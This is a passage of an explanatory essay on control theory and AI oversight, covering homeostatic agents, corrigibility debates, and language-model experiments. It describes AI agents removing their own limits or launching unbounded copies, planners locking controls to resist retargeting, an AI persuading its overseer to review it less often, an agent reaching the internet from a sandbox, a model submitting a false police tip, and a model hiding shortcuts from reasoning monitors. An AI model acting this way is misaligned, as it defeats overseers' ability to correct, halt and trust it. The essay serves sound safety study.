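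Byrnes thought the bloggers might have in mind the difference between solvable problems, such as putting three paperclips in a bin, and open-ended ones, such as making as much money as possible. He accepted the distinction but doubted that it would keep anyone safe, because developers who try to give an AI only solvable goals may give it open-ended ones by accident, and other people will choose open-ended goals on purpose.

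Another possible reading concerns convex and non-convex problems. A convex problem has a single valley, so going downhill always leads to the bottom. Stocking a warehouse and sweating the right amount are convex problems. Winning at chess and making a billion dollars are non-convex, because they require planning and comparing very different strategies. Byrnes complained that the stability of control systems belongs to convex problems, while companies want AI for non-convex ones. Adding a set point doesn't change the kind of problem, since making exactly a billion dollars is as hard to plan for as making at least a billion.

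He then considered an AI that is "lazy" in the way people are. Asked for a better solar cell, it would run some simulations, use the lab space it had and submit a decent design. It would not hack into competitors' systems, or stop people from switching it off, to get more time for experiments. Byrnes had two objections:

- Someone down the street will build a tireless AI, because it earns more and achieves more.
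- The lazy AI might delete the part of its code that makes it lazy, or launch a copy without that part. This takes little effort and gives a slightly better result by the AI's own standards.

The first objection applies to any safety measure that reduces performance, so it is more an argument for regulation or agreements than against this design. If the second objection is correct, the design itself is flawed.

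His last argument concerned instrumental convergence, the tendency of the same means, such as money, power and staying in operation, to serve very different goals. Slime Mold Time Mold had denied that this is a problem for cybernetic agents, arguing that dogs and squid do not spend their spare time gathering power, that people spend theirs watching television, and that an animal seeks more power mainly when it lacks the means to correct its errors.

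Byrnes replied with the story of Joe, a startup founder. A mob boss makes a credible threat to murder Joe's two young children in exactly ten years. Joe will gather money to hire guards, befriend the police chief and take care to stay alive. He will avoid LSD and even Buddhist enlightenment, because they might leave him content to let the world be as it is. Yet Joe has the same homeostatic drives as the person on the beach. Byrnes concluded that most people usually refrain from seeking power because social and moral drives make them want to follow norms.

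Joe's children are safe today, but he lacks the means to protect them if that changes. The bloggers could fit him into their exception by counting this future error, but the exception would then cover almost any agent that looks ahead. Byrnes gives a milder example elsewhere in the review. He sometimes skips a drink of water so that he won't need a toilet later, although his bladder has no error to correct yet.

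### What a planner gains at its target

The two sides are mostly describing different machines. A reactive controller that follows the rule $u=-ke$, with gain $k$ and error $e$, does nothing when the error is zero, regardless of what may happen later. It does come to rest, but it could not design a solar cell or stage a coup.

Suppose instead that a planner minimizes the expected square of the error at some later time. Since nobody knows that error yet, it has a mean and a variance, and

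$$\mathbb{E}[e^2] = (\mathbb{E}[e])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(e).$$

The first term is zero if the system will be on target on average. The second measures how uncertain the outcome is, and it can be large even when the present error is zero.

If Pihlakas's 100 paperclips are already in their bin and there is a 1 percent chance that someone empties it before the final count, the mean error is −1 and the variance is 99. The expected squared error is therefore 100. A reactive controller would leave the bin alone, but the planner can still improve its score with a lock, a camera or a second bin.

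| Chance of an empty bin | Expected squared error | Gain from the last reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | |
| 0.1% | 10 | 90 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 9 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Every further precaution has some benefit, so a planner that loses nothing by taking precautions never stops taking them. These precautions include keeping away people who might take the paperclips or switch the planner off. This supports Byrnes and the reader who worried about the delivery AI.

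But the gains shrink quickly and cannot total more than 100, whereas a paperclip maximizer's gains have no such ceiling. If each tenfold reduction in risk takes 5 units of effort, the planner makes the first two reductions but not the third. A real advantage of having a target is therefore that a modest effort requirement is enough to stop the planner.

The penalty on effort has to cover everything the planner sets in motion. If the planner does the work itself, it uses 10 units of effort and leaves an expected squared error of 1, for a total of 11. Suppose that launching a tireless copy takes 5 units of effort and that the copy's own work isn't counted. The copy can reduce the error to nearly zero, so the total is about 5, and the lazy planner delegates. If the copy's effort is counted too, delegating gives a higher total than when the planner does the work itself. Byrnes's objection therefore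 depends on how the designers count effort and on whether the AI can change how it is counted.

Other limits could work too. Designers could require only a 99 percent probability that the count is between 95 and 105. The bin already meets that standard, so the planner would have no reason either to buy a lock or to avoid buying one. Designers could also end the task at the final count, or deny the AI the means to rent servers. A second target, such as normal electricity use, would penalize building a fortress around the bin. But adding targets does not necessarily make the AI safer, because money and backups help it meet nearly all of them.

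### Aiming at an average

SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that do not maximize, has a design in which the variance term drops out. Its simplest agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a chosen value, called an aspiration. In the project's shopping example, an agent can walk to a market, which always works, or take public transport, which fails a third of the time. At the market, it can buy three or six apples.

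Suppose the aspiration is four apples. The agent could walk, then buy three apples with probability 2/3 and six with probability 1/3. Or it could take public transport and buy six if it arrives. Both plans average four apples. A planner that minimized expected squared error would instead walk and buy three apples every time, because the expected squared error would be 1, compared with 2 for the first plan and 8 for the second. The aspiration-based agent does not gain from certainty, so it has no reason to keep adding sensors and backups.

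An agent that ignores variance can also cause disaster. If the goal is to return the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level, an agent could meet it on average by choosing at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. SatisfIA's algorithm is designed to avoid such extremes by choosing at random between two intermediate actions, one expected to fall short and the other to overshoot, and by adjusting the aspiration as events unfold. The project proved that this meets the goal exactly if the agent's model of the world is correct and the aspiration lies between the lowest and highest expected totals the agent could achieve.

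Many plans can meet the same aspiration, so designers can choose among them by other criteria, such as low impact on the surroundings. They can also add a penalty for variance to rule out the ice age, but that gives the agent a reason to seek certainty again. The project also calls for people to write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the world model. This excludes agents that consist of a single large neural network, so the proof does not apply to language models.

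### Language models with a level to hold

Experiments have begun to test whether language models can hold a target. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduced small grid worlds for testing homeostasis and resource sharing. Language models were expensive to run in such worlds, so Pihlakas and his colleagues then built simpler, text-only tests. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports results for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each run ten times on each task for 100 steps.

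In the homeostasis task, the model receives the current level of an internal quantity and outputs the amount it will consume, with the aim of keeping the level at 100. Consumption only raises the level, while random changes can raise or lower it, so when the level is above 100 the model has to wait for a random change to bring it down. After each step the model receives a reward, which falls if the level is too low or too high.

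With one quantity, both models mostly succeeded, and in the rare failures the error did not keep growing. With two independent quantities, both models often started well but then drifted far above one of the targets. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first quantity near its target throughout. Starting at step 31, it consumed 15 units of the second, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until it consumed 325 at step 99. It finished 10,978 units above a target of 100. In another run, it was 48 units too high at step 62, consumed almost nothing until the excess had fallen to 31, and then went back to consuming 5 units in most steps. It ended 131 units too high.

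A different task offered two resources without an upper limit, and each additional unit of a resource was worth less than the one before. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all its effort into the first resource from step 11 and ended with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. Telling the models about the benefits of balancing the resources helped but did not prevent every failure.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not give failure rates. The nearest substitute is a list of verdicts in the project's code repository, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*. For the task with two targets, it lists Claude 3.5 Haiku as "failed" and GPT-4o mini as "failed in various ways, sometimes extremely". Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that some runs stayed successful to the end, but that a model usually does not recover once it has flipped. The published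 examples come from failed runs, so they show how bad a failure can get but not how common failures are.

The researchers compare these failures to runaway optimizers and suggest that the models may fall back on unbounded maximization. This is doubtful because the rewards fell as the excess grew, so a system that maximized them would have stayed at the target. The sequence 15, 20, 25 looks more like a model continuing a pattern in its own earlier answers. *BioBlue*'s revised abstract also proposes this explanation, but leaves open why the failures appear only with several objectives. If this explanation is correct, the failure is positive feedback in the strict sense, because each large answer makes another large answer more likely.

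Both models were small and are long out of date, and as of November 2026 Pihlakas and colleagues had not added newer ones to their account. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) ran a related test on more recent models, using agents that had to maximize the profits of a fictional hedge fund. The agents held to this goal well under pressure to abandon it. But when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often drifted too and failed to correct course. This fits the idea that models copy patterns, although the goal was to maximize a quantity rather than hold it at a certain level.

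Another approach puts the feedback loop outside the model. In the 2026 paper *The Pro-Action Operator*, Gerpe surrounds a language model with a regulator made of six linked parts that work like thermostats. The regulator's state appears in the model's prompt but does not determine its action. In repeated games of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray the other, agents with the regulator adjusted how much they cooperated depending on the opponent. The regulator can therefore influence what a model does, but these games do not test whether it would have stopped GPT-4o mini at 100.

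## Human oversight as a feedback loop, from Wiener's 1960 warning to 2026

Gerpe's regulator is a feedback loop around a single language model. People run a larger loop around every AI system they build. The target is the behavior they want, and evaluations and monitoring are the sensor. When the behavior they observe differs from the target, they correct it by retraining the system or shutting it down.

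Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that this loop fails if the machine acts faster than people can correct it. By then, checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener thought people might eventually work out why a machine had done something, but long after the explanation could help. He compared them to a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall.

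An off switch does not solve this problem by itself, because people may learn too late that they should use it. Wiener compared people in this position to a patient like the one in *Cybernetics* who could not feel where his legs were. In another of his examples, which requires no intelligent machinery, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

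### Fast halts and slow detection

In September, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox, a closed environment for running models. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster way to stop the company's research models. It promises that a job's model output will end within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

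A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to the central system. The software then refuses the job's next request for output from the model, but this cannot undo what the model has already done. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them each time. If the central system fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system works again.

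The steps before the halt can take much longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the procedure OpenAI announced in August. Automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must then pause the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If both steps take the full time, a 35-second halt adds about one percent to that hour. The November system can avoid the hour's delay because its monitors can also pause a job directly.

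All these times start when a monitor detects something. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's October report, detecting the tip and reporting it to the police took about two months. That is roughly 150,000 times as long as 35 seconds, though the two figures come from different companies and measure different parts of the loop. A faster halt would have made no difference to the tip.

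A late shutdown gives the system more time to do damage, but it cannot overshoot the way late retraining can. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse fewer harmless requests, then receives more complaints about the old version and repeats the training. The model may now comply with requests it should refuse. Any delayed feedback loop overshoots like this when its gain is too high.

### Why a planner might resist correction

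A good sensor and a working switch are enough for human oversight only if the AI system does not interfere with them. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns up the heating when an open window lets in cold air, whether the wind blew the window open or someone opened it to cool the room. It counteracts the person's correction as it would any other disturbance. It does not resist a new setting, but only because it cannot predict that someone will turn the dial.

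If a planner has a target of 20 degrees and expects someone to turn the dial to 17, it predicts an error of 3 degrees for as long as the new setting lasts, because it evaluates the future against its present target. Locking the dial would prevent that error, so the planner has a reason to lock it even though its goal is a set point. The hope that homeostatic agents will be easier to interrupt therefore depends on designers removing that reason. They also have to preserve what Flint called retargetability, since overseers need to be able to change the target.

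Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept human correction or shutdown without undermining it. In a 2015 paper, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong argued that nearly all rational agents have a reason to preserve their preferences, since an agent that lets people change what it wants can expect its future self to pursue something else. Greater intelligence would therefore not make a system corrigible, and might make it better at preventing people from changing its goals.

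### A broad basin of attraction

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, argued that designers do not have to get an AI's preferences exactly right. He considered an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the overseer's wish to be able to correct it. Such an agent switches off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer wants it to at that moment. It does not need an accurate picture of human values to work out that the overseer wants this, or that people do not want it to lie to them.

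Christiano then considered the systems that such an agent would help build. An ordinary agent prefers successors that share its own preferences, so if it starts with a distorted version of what its overseer wants, it passes on the distortion. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only approximately, it knows the overseer would want the approximation to improve. It therefore helps people find and remove its faults, and agents that start with different faults all move toward what the overseer wants.

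Christiano called this a broad basin of attraction. He compared developing such systems to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam. The argument does not cover an agent that cooperates only as a means to its own ends. He warned that such an agent and its overseer become adversaries if their long-term values differ even slightly. He also called the argument informal and granted that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the basin.

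His reasoning includes no estimate of how wide the basin is or how quickly faults shrink. Researchers could test a limited version of his claim by giving several models different known faults, letting each help train its successor, and checking whether the faults shrink from one generation to the next.

The basin also depends on the overseer's preferences staying the same, and an AI system that talks to its overseer can change them. Suppose an overseer wants to review an AI's work every week, and the AI convinces her that once a month is enough. Monthly review now matches her preference, so the loop has no error to correct and won't restore weekly review. The loop still works, but the AI has chosen its target. Wiener described something similar in 1960, when he suggested that clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome must often have dominated their masters.

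Christiano's partial answer was that an agent considering an action because it is manipulative can easily predict that the overseer would object. He thought it much easier to judge whether someone is being misled than to invent the deception. This works better against a planned deception than against a series of honest-sounding arguments, each of which the overseer would be happy to hear. Designers cannot simply forbid persuasion, because overseers sometimes change their minds for good reasons. People who have not talked to the AI could provide some of the missing correction by comparing the current target with the original one.

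### A cargo ship tested on a lake

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, accepted that testing reveals faults but argued that it stops revealing them too early. He imagined a builder who can test a cargo ship on a lake as often as he likes but must promise his customer that it will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder soon finds leaks, drag and bad reactions to certain loads, and fixes them until the ship passes every test. After that, he learns nothing new from the lake. He must instead estimate the greatest stress waves can cause and work out how strong each part must be.

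The lake stands for the period when an AI system has little power and has not yet thought about improving itself. The ocean stands for a laboratory where it has run ten large research projects and helped redesign itself. Gillen gave examples of human faults that appear only under such conditions. A person may follow a good habit until he examines it and decides he does not endorse it. Another may behave well by imagining a mentor's reaction, then stop once he believes he knows more than the mentor. An AI with a similar fault may be unable to report it during testing, because it can only guess what it will later conclude.

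A reader asked why an AI could not notice such a change while it was happening and warn its overseers. Gillen granted that it could if the change was gradual, but thought that people usually see at once whether they endorse a habit. Someone else pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, and Gillen agreed that this was a decent analogy. Christiano's argument could still hold for gradual changes like this, since overseers could step in during the early stages.

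Repairs can also make the remaining faults harder to find. The easiest way to remove bad behavior from a trained network is to train against examples of it. Gillen objected that researchers then do not know whether they have removed the cause or only taught the network to pass the test.

Google described a related accident in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. One interpretation is that the loop corrected its sensor rather than the model's behavior, like warming a thermostat's sensor with a match while the house stays cold. The figures do not show that the model was trying to hide anything.

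OpenAI's monitors also read models' reasoning. Fortune cites research showing that such reasoning does not always accurately describe a model's motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew this and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

Max Harms had relied on the basin idea in his 2024 plan, Corrigibility as Singular Target, which proposed giving an AI the single goal of empowering the people in charge of it, without manipulating them. In 2025, after conversations with Gillen and others, he conceded that the basin image hides a serious difficulty. A model may behave almost as its designers want, yet making it fully corrigible may require an almost entirely new system. He also came to expect that, without better theory, developers would stop finding faults long before they had finished.

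Harms also found a mistake in his formula for human power. It subtracted how well things turn out when people's actions match their values, as they normally do, so an AI could raise its score by making those outcomes worse. He discarded the formula but still defends corrigibility as a target. He considers it simpler than the whole of human values, and thinks people might recover from a near miss at corrigibility, whereas a near miss at human values could be catastrophic. He also thinks it would be wiser not to build such an AI until people are better at alignment.

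Even if tests miss some faults, each repair still lowers the risk. Gillen raised this reply himself and agreed with it, but added that the gains level off quickly. An invented example shows how both can be true. A system has 100 faults, tests can reveal 80 of them, and developers try to repair half of the visible faults in each round. In the last column, one attempt in five only hides the fault.

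| Rounds completed | Visible faults | Hidden faults if every repair works | Hidden faults if one repair in five fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 34 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 35 |

The total number of faults falls in every round, even when some repairs fail. But it never falls below 20 if all the repairs work, or below 36 if one in five fails, while the number of visible faults approaches zero. The repairs could increase the danger if developers respond to clean test results by giving the system more freedom. Gillen expects them to do this, and considers the present approach almost certain to fail. He bases this judgment on rough personal estimates of how many faults would escape testing, and he acknowledged that such estimates can be too high or too low.

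### Oversight in the terms of control theory

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come true anyway, such as the sun rising, do not count. To be in control, people must be able to set and change their goals. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and subordinate goals that fit the main ones.

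By this definition, the overseer who agreed to monthly reviews may have lost some control even though her loop still works, because the AI influenced her choice of goal. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, for example when courts receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can handle. These distinctions help locate a failure, but Chin and colleagues do not derive conditions under which a loop becomes unstable. They leave "plausibly" and "reliably" to be interpreted case by case, so two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether someone is in control.

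*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) uses more of the mathematics. Its "alignment control stack" divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, from hardware through training and behavior to society. For each layer, Perrier asks what people can measure and what they can change. A problem in one layer may need a correction in another, as when developers change the training data because a model has harmed people.

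The paper's worked example connects training with behavior. It represents the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, by a list $w_t$ and a safety score by $y_t$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^{\top} w_t + v_t .$$

Here $u_t$ is the correction, and $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are random noise. The list $c$ gives how much each weight contributes to the score, and the example assumes people know it. For many systems of this form, a standard theorem shows that the best controller estimates the weights from the scores, then chooses its correction as if the estimate were exact.

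The theorem is sound, but a single score contains too little information for Perrier to use it this way. Suppose there are two weights, and the score equals the first weight plus noise. If the second weight also takes a random step with a variance of 1 each round, its variance grows by 100 over 100 rounds, and none of this can be detected from the score. Perrier assumes that the accuracy of the estimate settles to a constant level, but the equation for that level has a solution only if the training noise moves the weights along a single direction. Control engineers call a state unobservable when they can't determine it from the measurements, which is a precise form of Gillen's problem with the lake.

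Perrier anticipates the objection that language models are too complex for such equations, and replies that control theory has methods for uncertain systems and that even approximate models can provide useful safety bounds. Those methods still need some description of the uncertainty, such as a limit on how wrong the equations can be or the probabilities of different disturbances. An engineer heating a room can measure the error in degrees and how quickly heat escapes. Corrigibility has no agreed unit of error, and no tested equation describes how it changes from one version of an AI to the next. Without these, nobody can calculate the width of Christiano's basin or how much delay in retraining is safe.
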